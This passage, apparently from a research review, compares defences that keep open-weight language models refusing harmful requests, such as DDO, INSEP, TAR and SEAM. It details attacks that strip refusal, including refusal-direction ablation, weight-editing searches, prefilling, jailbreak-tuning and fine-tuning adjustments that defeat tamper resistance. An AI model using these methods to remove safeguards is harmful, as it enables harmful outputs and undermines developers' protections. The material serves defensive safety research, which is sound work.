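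Gao and colleagues tested four models against an automated search that tried 200 edits to the weights, counting only edits that left the model's ordinary predictions almost unchanged. The defence raised the lowest refusal rate the search could reach from 16.25% to 71.75% on average. When they allowed ten times as much change, the defended models' average fell to 54%. But on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, with the standard limit on changes halved, the defence helped the attacker, because the search lowered refusals to 78% with the defence and only to 97% without it.

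### Making the averages overlap

INSEP adds no false signal. Brugere and colleagues train the model so that harmful and harmless requests become hard to tell apart along the direction an attacker would estimate. They measure how far each activation extends along r̂ and compute

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² ÷ (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If the harmful mean is 7, the harmless mean is 2, and both variances are 1, separability is (7 − 2)² ÷ 2 = 12.5. If training moves the harmful mean to 3, separability falls to (3 − 2)² ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the two groups largely overlap.

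Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the score just by shrinking its activations. Halving every activation divides both the squared gap between the means and the variances by four, so the ratio stays the same. Training can still lower the score by spreading each group out. With means of 7 and 2 and variances of 25, separability is also 0.5. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, training reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the typical spread within each group from 0.39 to 1.33.

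Separability is one of four terms in the loss:

loss = λ₁ × (separability ÷ starting separability) + λ₂ × refusal error + λ₃ × answer error + λ₄ × prefill error

The refusal error measures how far the model has moved from its original refusals of harmful requests, and the answer error does the same for its answers to harmless ones. The prefill error is the refusal error measured when the reply already begins with agreement. The four λ values set how much each term counts. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

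At each step, the training software also simulates the attacker. It draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, picks 64 of each that are especially easy to tell apart, and estimates a new direction from them. It then trains the model to reduce separability along that direction. Otherwise, the model could lower its average separability and still leave some kinds of request easy to distinguish.

### Why refusal can survive

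A model can distinguish two groups of requests whose average activations are identical. Suppose harmful requests have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so difference-in-means finds no direction to remove. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. Later layers can compute products like this, so the model could still refuse only the harmful requests.

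Completely erasing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests would destroy refusal, because the model would either answer the harmful requests or refuse the harmless ones. Some existing methods, such as LEACE, make a concept undetectable to any linear classifier. Brugere and colleagues argue that applying them to refusal would remove the behaviour too. INSEP reduces the difference along one estimated direction at a time, while its other loss terms keep the model refusing. The model therefore has to learn a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the estimated direction.

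Measurements on the small Llama model fit this account. Before training, a harmful prompt projected further along the estimated direction than a harmless one in 99.7% of comparisons. After training, this fell to 48.8%, which is about chance. But a linear classifier that also accounted for the spread in each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

Brugere and colleagues also tested removing the direction that this classifier uses, as an attacker could. On the undefended model, this raised the harm score from 0.08 to 0.40, less than the 0.54 from ordinary ablation. On the INSEP model, the score was only 0.036, about the same as the 0.032 from ordinary ablation. The classifier's direction already separates the prompts at the first layer of the undefended model, before the model has computed whether to refuse, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about.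 These tests rule out two directions as the carrier of refusal in the defended model, but they don't identify what carries it.

On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the full method scored 0.88 on a composite of harm and reply quality, compared with about 0.47 for the undefended model. Removing the separability term from the loss lowered the score to 0.71, so more than half of the improvement came from the rest of the training, which includes ordinary practice at refusing. The term mattered most against ordinary ablation, where removing it raised the harm score from 0.05 to 0.38.

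Removing the answer error made the model look safer, with less harm under all five attacks. But only 58% of its replies answered the question, and its composite score fell to 0.49. The method therefore needs the constraint on harmless answers to hide the refusal signal without damaging the model.

### Whether these defences rely on secrecy

Muhamed and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Their attacker knows that the developer used DDO and can change their attack in response, but doesn't have the original model. The defence therefore works only if the original weights stay secret. Truong states the same condition for AMRA, because someone with the original weights can ablate those instead.

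These defences are useful only if the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the model. The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models in the experiments were already public in unprotected form, so an attacker could ignore the defended copies. A developer therefore has to apply the defence before the first release. Muhamed and colleagues also suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO to uploaded models, but this helps only if the unprotected file isn't available elsewhere.

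An attacker with only the defended model might look for the edited neurons and switch them off. DDO makes this harder because the neurons measure along the true refusal direction, while the attacker has only the corrupted estimate. In the middle layers of three models, the two directions were almost at right angles. But the neurons weren't well hidden. When Muhamed and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely they matched the attacker's estimate, the edited neuron came first in three of the four layers they describe and fourth in the other. Their attempts to undo DDO this way restored only some of the attack's success.

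INSEP has no decoy neurons for an attacker to find. Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose the prompts, and the defence held even when they came from a collection it hadn't trained on. But it assumes that the attacker estimates directions linearly, and that the training prompts are varied enough to cover the attacker's. The standard version trains only on activations at the last token of the prompt. When an attack used the token before it, the harm score on the small Llama model was 0.13, compared with 0.04 at the last token. Brugere and colleagues describe INSEP as making attacks that estimate a direction harder to carry out, and don't claim that it stops every attacker.

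*Bait-and-Recover* depends more on the attacker using the usual method. Gao and colleagues tested it only against an attacker who estimates the direction as a difference between averages, and they leave open whether other estimates, such as ones based on medians, would get past the bait. Truong also tested only one attack and notes that repeated searches or nonlinear methods might defeat AMRA.

Wollschläger and colleagues find directions by optimisation, without comparing average activations. Neither the theorem behind DDO nor the separability term in INSEP covers this method.

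Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, and Gao and colleagues claim no protection against it. In a side test on the small Llama model, Brugere and colleagues found that 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning raised the harm score to 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

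## How these defences compare when the attacker adapts

Most of the tests described so far used only the attack that the defence's developers had in mind. Two studies from 2026 each ran the same attacks against several defences, and their rankings differ a good deal. Muhamed and colleagues compared their own decoy method, DDO, with six defences that retrain the model. Brugere and colleagues compared their own defence, INSEP, which makes the attacker's two averages overlap, with six others. Neither study includes the other's defence, and DDO came out only after the INSEP experiments were done.

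### One Llama model, three kinds of attacker

Muhamed and colleagues ran their fullest comparison on Llama 3 8B, using published versions of the retrained defences. Standard ablation estimates the refusal direction once and removes it. A stronger attacker runs an automated search over 200 edits to the weights and keeps the most successful. Another measures the defended model repeatedly, and the table gives its best result over eight rounds. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests, worded to look harmful, the model answered before any attack. All figures are percentages. "Circuit breakers" is the common name for representation rerouting.

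| Defence | Standard ablation | Weight-editing search | Repeated measurement | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8 | 82.3 | not reported | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

All five defences look successful against standard ablation. The search then removes nearly all the protection of ReFAT and latent adversarial training, which could not be predicted from the first column. RepBend holds up best. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that this is because its training ties refusal to many weights, while DDO's edits are confined to a few neurons and are easier to target, but they didn't test this explanation.

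The figures for repeated measurement come from one grading model, whereas the two columns before them average three. With that grader, the undefended model's worst case is 73%, so RepBend improves on it by 15 points and circuit breakers don't improve on it. The 65% for DDO also comes from a different version than the rest of its row, with eight groups of decoys instead of a single decoy neuron per layer. That version scored 0.1% against standard ablation and 22.7% against the search, so mixing the two versions in one row changes little. But when Muhamed and colleagues tuned the eight-group version separately, its worst case rose to 75%.

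Success rates also don't measure how good a model the attacker ends up with. Against circuit breakers, the attacker reached 75% in the third round, and the model still scored 7.11 out of 10 for open-ended conversation, close to the 7.47 the undefended model scored after a single ablation. Against ReFAT, the attacker didn't reach 60% until the seventh round, when the conversation score was 3.46. ReFAT therefore leaves the attacker with a much worse model, but the attack still takes little effort, since all eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

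Damage of this kind also helps explain the low figures for standard ablation. After one round, ReFAT's conversation score had dropped from 7.37 to 2.46 and RepBend's from 7.69 to 4.00, so the models may have given fewer harmful answers partly because they could hardly converse. RepBend's score recovered to 8.29 after the second round, when the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

The model defended with DDO stayed coherent throughout, but the defence failed when the attacker removed more directions at once. With 32 directions removed, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Those 32 directions are less than 1% of the dimensions in the model's residual stream.

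Someone who holds the weights can also reword the request instead of changing the activations. An automated attack that does only this succeeded 37.5% of the time against DDO, about twenty times as often as standard ablation did, and between 30% and 44% of the time against the retrained defences.

### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues made a broader comparison, covering eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights and five attacks. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove one or more directions, and the fifth is prefilling. The team trained every defence three times on each model and repeated most of the attacks with different samples of prompts. Besides INSEP, ReFAT, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, they included ART (which trains against ablation of the most damaging layer), AMRA (which moves the refusal signal to an alias) and Booster (which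 defends against harmful fine-tuning).

The ranking uses the composite score introduced earlier, which multiplies safety under attack by reply quality and by the share of exam accuracy retained. The table gives averages over the eight models, or seven for AMRA, which doesn't fit the design of Microsoft's Phi-4.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack | Models scoring below undefended |
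|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 |

By harm alone AMRA would come second, but it is last by the composite. On the 2-billion-weight Gemma model its harm score was 0.007, and only 17% of its replies addressed the question. The small Llama model with latent adversarial training, whose harm score of 0.003 and 86% over-refusal came up earlier, also kept only about two thirds of its exam accuracy, so its composite is

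0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087

against 0.376 for the same model with no added defence.

ReFAT, by contrast, ranks low because models defended with it gave more harmful answers under attack than the undefended models did. Replies stayed coherent and direct on every model, and over-refusal was rare.

An average over attacks can hide a complete failure against one of them. Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings for five of the methods on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, with 100 attempts per method. The best settings raised the overall score for circuit breakers from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP with default settings. But with those settings, circuit breakers had a harm score of 0.82 under ordinary ablation, no better than having no defence. Scored on that attack alone, circuit breakers would get about 0.16. The search had selected for low harm under only two of the five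 attacks, and ordinary ablation wasn't one of them.

INSEP keeps its lead under most changes to the scoring. Of the seven defences, only INSEP and ART train against prefilling, which could have given INSEP an advantage, but excluding prefilling lowers its average only from 0.799 to 0.789. INSEP did worst on Mistral 7B, where it scored 0.63 and all five attacks succeeded to some degree. Under the worst attack on that model, circuit breakers scored slightly higher than INSEP (0.58 against 0.56), even though 38% of their replies were incoherent. On Phi-4, INSEP refused 22% of harmless requests.

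INSEP was weakest against attacks that departed from the estimate it trains against. On four of the eight models, the most damaging attack removed several directions at once. When the attacker on the small Llama model could also choose where in the prompt to take measurements, INSEP's worst harm score reached 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. A version trained on more positions lowered that score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many training steps.

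### Why the two studies disagree

Muhamed and colleagues found ReFAT nearly as good as any defence against ordinary ablation, while Brugere and colleagues found it worse than no defence. The two teams used mostly different models, which explains part of the gap, but both tested Mistral 7B. On that model, the studies agree about ReFAT, against which ordinary ablation succeeded 58% of the time in one study and produced a harm score of 0.59 in the other. They disagree about circuit breakers (35% and 0.01) and latent adversarial training (4% and 0.71).

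The difference between a success rate and an average harm score can't explain the gap between 4% and 0.71, so the trained models themselves must have differed. In the study by Muhamed and colleagues, Mistral with latent adversarial training answered 64% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the version by Brugere and colleagues answered about 94% on a similar test. Muhamed and colleagues had evidently trained a much more cautious model under the same name. With circuit breakers it was the other way round, and the version that resisted ablation often wrote incoherently.

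These differences come from how each team configured the competing defences. Muhamed and colleagues tried three to five configurations of each retrained defence on every model except Llama 3, and kept the one that best resisted ablation. DDO got 30 trials per model, though each took only minutes. Brugere and colleagues mostly used each method's default settings, and had to reimplement ReFAT, ART and AMRA from their papers because no code was public. A low score in either table may therefore reflect a poor configuration as much as a weakness in the defence itself.

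### Why results don't carry over between models

Muhamed and colleagues also ran standard ablation on five other models. The table gives its success rate in percent.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 84.9 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 0.0 | 77.6 | 65.0 | 35.2 | 6.5 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 5.5 | 81.0 | 13.3 |
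| Latent adversarial training | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 59.2 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Circuit breakers give near-perfect protection on Llama 3 but almost none on Qwen3. Differences in training may explain some of this gap, since the Llama version is a published one and Muhamed and colleagues trained the Qwen version themselves. They tried to rule this out by doubling the training of any defence that still let more than half of the attacks through, and by having Claude Opus 4.6 propose settings for every combination of defence and model. The extra training usually helped little, and the proposed settings never beat the best ones already found.

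Several of the zeros are also misleading. With latent adversarial training, the Yi and Qwen3 models answered almost no harmless requests either. Before ablation, Yi answered 50% of harmful requests with circuit breakers, compared with 27% with no defence. After ablation, the version with circuit breakers answered none, so an attacker would do better not to ablate it.

Models differ in which individual layers refusal depends on, and this directly affects some defences. Muhamed and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and found that this noticeably reduced refusal for 6 of 40 layers in GLM-4, 8 of 32 in Llama 3 and 42 of 48 in Yi. On Qwen3, one form of ablation succeeded 80% of the time when DDO's decoys were placed among such layers and 35% when they were placed earlier. But the number of such layers doesn't predict which models circuit breakers will protect, since they did well on both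 GLM-4 and Yi but failed on Gemma, whose count lies between theirs.

Some models may not be vulnerable to the loss of a single direction. Reblitz-Richardson looked for one that would remove refusal from the smaller gpt-oss model. The best usable direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Another removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. A defence that protects Llama from the loss of one direction may add little to such a model, and its results on Llama don't predict how well it would resist an attack that works on the other model.

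### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have tested DDO or INSEP itself. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes deceiving attackers after they have removed refusal, gives the same 65% for DDO under repeated measurement, but it cites that figure and did not repeat the experiment.

The closest thing to a replication is a test of the idea behind INSEP. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model to have more similar average activations for harmful and harmless requests, while keeping its predictions close to the original's. Unlike INSEP, their method didn't include a simulated attacker or practice against prefilling. They then counted how many directions an attacker had to remove before the model refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests.

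The training raised the number of directions needed to break refusal from 4 to 11 in the first test, where the attacker could take estimates from only some of the model's layers. With every layer available, 3 directions were enough to break refusal in the trained model, while 20 were not enough in the untrained one. The untrained model isn't that robust, since 4 directions were enough in the first test. An attack that picks directions one at a time can do worse when it has more to choose from. The trained model's result suggests that refusal had moved towards the layers the first test left out and was no less localized than before.

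Merchan and colleagues also optimised the attack directly on each finished model. With four directions removed, the trained model refused 22% of harmful requests and the untrained one 31%. On a small Qwen model, the training reduced the number of directions needed from 2 to 1. These results show that overlapping averages alone are not enough, but each comes from a single training run on a small model, so they don't show that INSEP would fail in the same way.

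ReFAT did better in these experiments. Under the optimised attack, it still refused 60% of harmful requests with one direction removed and 76% with 16, though it also refused 18% to 26% of harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues had tested ReFAT on the same Llama model and found that it made ablation more harmful, though the model refused only 7% of harmless requests. Merchan and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights, while Brugere and colleagues trained only a small added set, which may be why Merchan and colleagues' version was more robust and more inclined to refuse. In a shorter training run, adding the penalty for departing from the original predictions cut refusals of harmless requests from 27% to under 2%, but the model's score on the MMLU exam fell by 3.7 points.

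### What the comparisons leave out

The most important gap in the evidence for INSEP is that it has not been tested against an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model, given what such an attack did to the simpler method. The automated search that Brugere and colleagues used does adapt to the defended model, but it starts from the difference between averages, which is the signal INSEP suppresses.

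Both studies largely leave out fine-tuning. In the small test mentioned earlier, it undid the other six defences as well as INSEP. All seven ended within 0.07 of the undefended model's harm score, four of them above it. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out because it didn't separate the defences from one another, but for someone choosing a safeguard, the result means that none of the seven helped. Models built to resist fine-tuning were in turn vulnerable to ablation and prefilling, which raised attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

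The models tested are also small. The largest has 14 billion weights for INSEP and 24 billion for DDO, while the larger gpt-oss model has almost 117 billion. Neither defence behaved the same way on two models of similar size, so these results give little basis for predicting how either would perform on a model several times larger.

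## Training models to resist fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training targets fine-tuning, which the defences described so far do little to stop. The developer trains a model before release so that later training on harmful examples either fails to bring back the harmful behaviour or ruins the model.

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. The gradient g of a loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, so the attacker moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

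new θ = θ − ηg

Here θ is all the model's weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The attacker repeats this step on successive batches of harmful examples. The defender can't prevent these steps but can choose the starting weights.

### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes one version that restricts knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks, and another that strengthens refusal. The gains for refusal were small, so most later tests examine the knowledge version.

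TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't yet have to resist tampering. The training software then fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm, then repeats the process with another simulated attack. The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

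λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is low when the model is still safe with those weights. L_retain keeps the released model useful. It combines the model's prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for any change in its residual stream on that text. The two λ values set the balance between L_TR and L_retain.

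How to adjust the original weights depends on how changing them would alter the weights at the end of the simulated attack. TAR assumes that any change to the starting weights changes the final weights by the same amount. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 5)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 5. Increasing the starting weight by 1 therefore increases the final weight by 0.9 after one step, but by only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 after ten. TAR treats both as 1. This approximation makes training practical, but in this example it becomes less accurate as the simulated attack gets longer.

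The choice of L_TR also matters. An obvious option is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. TAR's developers found that this raised the loss only for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For the knowledge version, they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. The attacked model's predictions on hazardous text should then be no better than random guesses. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its run.

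### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that defences of this kind make harmful training harder but not impossible. The gradient still leads towards harmful behaviour, so an attacker can compensate with more data or a higher learning rate. Their method, SEAM, is designed so that harmful training destroys the model's ordinary abilities.

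SEAM computes one gradient on harmful answers, g_harm, and another on ordinary harmless answers, g_good. Its main term is the cosine similarity between them:

L_sd = cos(g_harm, g_good)

Minimising this term turns the gradients in opposite directions. A small step of harmful training changes the loss on harmless text by about

−η × (g_harm · g_good)

Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss, g_harm, is (3, 4) and the gradient of the harmless loss, g_good, is (−4, −3). Their dot product is −24 and their cosine similarity is −0.96. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of harmful training lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.24. If g_good were (4, 3), the same step would lower the harmless loss by about 0.24.

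The full objective adds two terms:

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

L_ul falls as the model's error on harmful answers rises. Raising that error moves the model further from harmful behaviour, so an attacker needs more steps, and each step does more damage. L_up is the model's error on refusals of the same harmful requests. The objective does not directly reward good answers to harmless requests. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved the model's abilities better.

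Minimising L_sd requires knowing how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, a full table of these second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid the table by computing each gradient again at slightly shifted weights:

change of g along v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] ÷ ε

They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, although rounding errors dominate if ε is too small. Training then takes 500 steps with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples.

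In the SEAM paper's own tests, mild attacks left the model's harmfulness low, and intensive ones made the model collapse. If that held for every attack, SEAM would be more valuable than a defence that only increases the number of training steps an attacker needs. But SEAM's objective makes the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks oppose each other only near the released weights, and this opposition may fade as fine-tuning moves the weights away. An attacker can also mix harmless examples into the training data, which works against the damage to the model.

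### Repeating the original tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. It used the released models and considered only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were built to resist.

TAR's developers first claimed that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after testing it against 28 adversaries. Their defended Llama 3 8B scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the score expected from guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated some of the original attacks, two of which had reportedly left the score at that level and a third of which had raised it to about 45%. They ran each attack five times for 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number in the original claim, shuffling the training examples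 differently each time. The highest-scoring run of every attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%.

RepNoise failed in the same way. Its developers had tested it with the examples in a fixed order, so repeating their test always gave the same result. When the order varied, the best of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates.

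Averaging also hid a failure against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The TAR paper had reported that LoRA largely broke the defence, but its main results were averaged over 28 adversaries, only 2 of which used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be under 28%. The adversaries weren't very varied either, since 20 of them fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings.

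Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were very large during the first few steps, and the resulting jumps in the weights probably broke the model. When they made the start of training gentler, the attack succeeded much more consistently and used about the same amount of compute. TAR's protection may therefore have come largely from instability at the start of training, which an attacker who studies the defended model can work around.

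Models trained with TAR and RepNoise still contained the hazardous knowledge they had supposedly lost. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text covering knowledge the defence wasn't meant to remove largely restored its score on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back much of its harmful behaviour. Neither set of training data could have taught the models the hazardous material again.

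The results also depended on how the questions were asked. An earlier release of the TAR model scored at chance on the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and took the answers from its full replies. A second release fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

The table compares that second release with the original Llama 3 8B. All figures are percentages.

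| Test | Original | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |

MMLU again shows much less damage than the other tests. The model also answered more harmful requests than before, perhaps because the new training had partly undone its original refusal training.

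The current version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps and lists 26 adversaries. Qi and colleagues recommend stating such limits precisely, as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Several hundred steps

Casper and colleagues estimate that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Developers report larger figures, but these often count training examples, so the two aren't directly comparable. One step usually processes a batch of examples, so with 64 in each batch, 10,000 examples take only about 156 steps. The different units may explain some of the gap, but TAR's original claim of 5,000 was in steps.

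Withstanding several hundred steps of fine-tuning is still an improvement. According to Casper and colleagues, outside teams have consistently undone ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. But the methods that last longer tend to make the model considerably less knowledgeable and fluent, as TAR does.

They also point out that developers have trained each defence against only a narrow class of attacks. Training against more varied attacks might give broader protection. But once a model has learned something, it may be that no further training can put that knowledge out of reach.

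### Ablating models built to resist fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM without training the models. They applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B, then ablated the refusal direction in one layer at a time at several strengths, for 96 variants in all. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any variant produced a harmful answer. The table gives success rates in percent on three sets of harmful requests.

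| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
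| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 (or 77) | 38 |

SEAM offers little protection against ablation. A single ablation also leaves the model largely intact, lowering its MMLU score from 63.0% to 61.5%. Ablation doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so it doesn't trigger the damage that SEAM is designed to cause.

TAR appears to do better, but the evidence is inconsistent. The paper's main results show 33% for ablation on HarmBench, while two of its other tables show 77% for what is described as the same search. The two figures can't both be right, because in those other tables 20 randomly chosen variants already succeed on 66% of requests, and trying more variants can't lower the share of requests for which at least one works. The paper contains no explanation for the difference. Depending on which figure is correct, ablation either hardly affects TAR on HarmBench or more than doubles the number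 of harmful answers. The AdvBench figures for TAR also differ, at 62% and 68%, but those for BeaverTails agree, as do all the figures for SEAM.

Even the BeaverTails result depends on the experimental setup and the number of attempts. In a separate experiment with other BeaverTails requests and a different grading model, ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% with no defence. In the main experiment, a single variant chosen in advance succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, barely above the 5% with no attack. Someone who holds the weights can try all 96 variants, so the higher figures better reflect the real threat.

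TAR's apparent resistance came with a drop in MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. It also didn't carry over to a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, where ablation raised the attack success rate from 5% to 76%.

Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned the defended Llama models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, which an attacker could easily do. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with no defence, 73% with SEAM and 50% with TAR. SEAM therefore gave almost no protection against this form of the attack it was designed to stop, though it may have been weakened because Kuo and colleagues trained it on different data than its developers had used.

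*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, reached a similar conclusion with other models. It covers a 9-billion-weight Qwen model, a smaller model whose developers had built safety into its pre-training, and a 1-billion-weight Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining prefilling with malicious system prompts substantially increased harmful answers, as did ablating refusal, and neither attack involves training. The study recommends testing models before release against changes to prompts, activations and weights.

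### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbs the model's activations while it runs. The researchers tried 40 settings for each model and attack. They discarded settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%, and kept the most harmful result from the rest.

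They scored each reply's harm from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. The worst attack scored above 0.74 on every model. Without the limit on lost ability, some of the models with the highest harm scores would have been of little use to an attacker. One version of Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request comes with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt, was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning that changed all the weights and 0.81 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning with LoRA.

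The activation-level attack was weaker than fine-tuning on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Like the attack Schwinn used to defeat circuit breakers, it searches for changes to a model's activations that draw out harmful answers. None of the nine attacks ablated the refusal direction, so this result doesn't show that ablation is weaker than fine-tuning.

Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences: TAR, ReFAT, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and CRL, an extension of circuit breakers. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this loss was due to format, since 22% of the TAR model's replies didn't give the letter of an answer. A more lenient grader raised its score to 0.24, still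 little more than half the undefended model's.

A second method of scoring harm gave TAR a better result, with an average of 0.41 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Both methods give lower scores to vague or unconvincing replies, so the TAR model may score lower partly because it writes worse answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with about 8 billion weights. On the chat version of Llama 3, TAR lowered average harm under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, yet average harm was still at least 0.70. The seven defences did not include SEAM, but they did include SDD, which is also meant to make harmful fine-tuning produce a worse model. On the chat version of Llama 3 and on Qwen3 8B, average harm with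 SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

The defences did better against a weaker attack with few training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, which then lowered the harm score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A version of TAR lowered it on Llama 3 from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every configuration of both defences. They may protect users whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but they don't stop a deliberate attacker.

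In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. With LoRA fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Measuring safety during an attack

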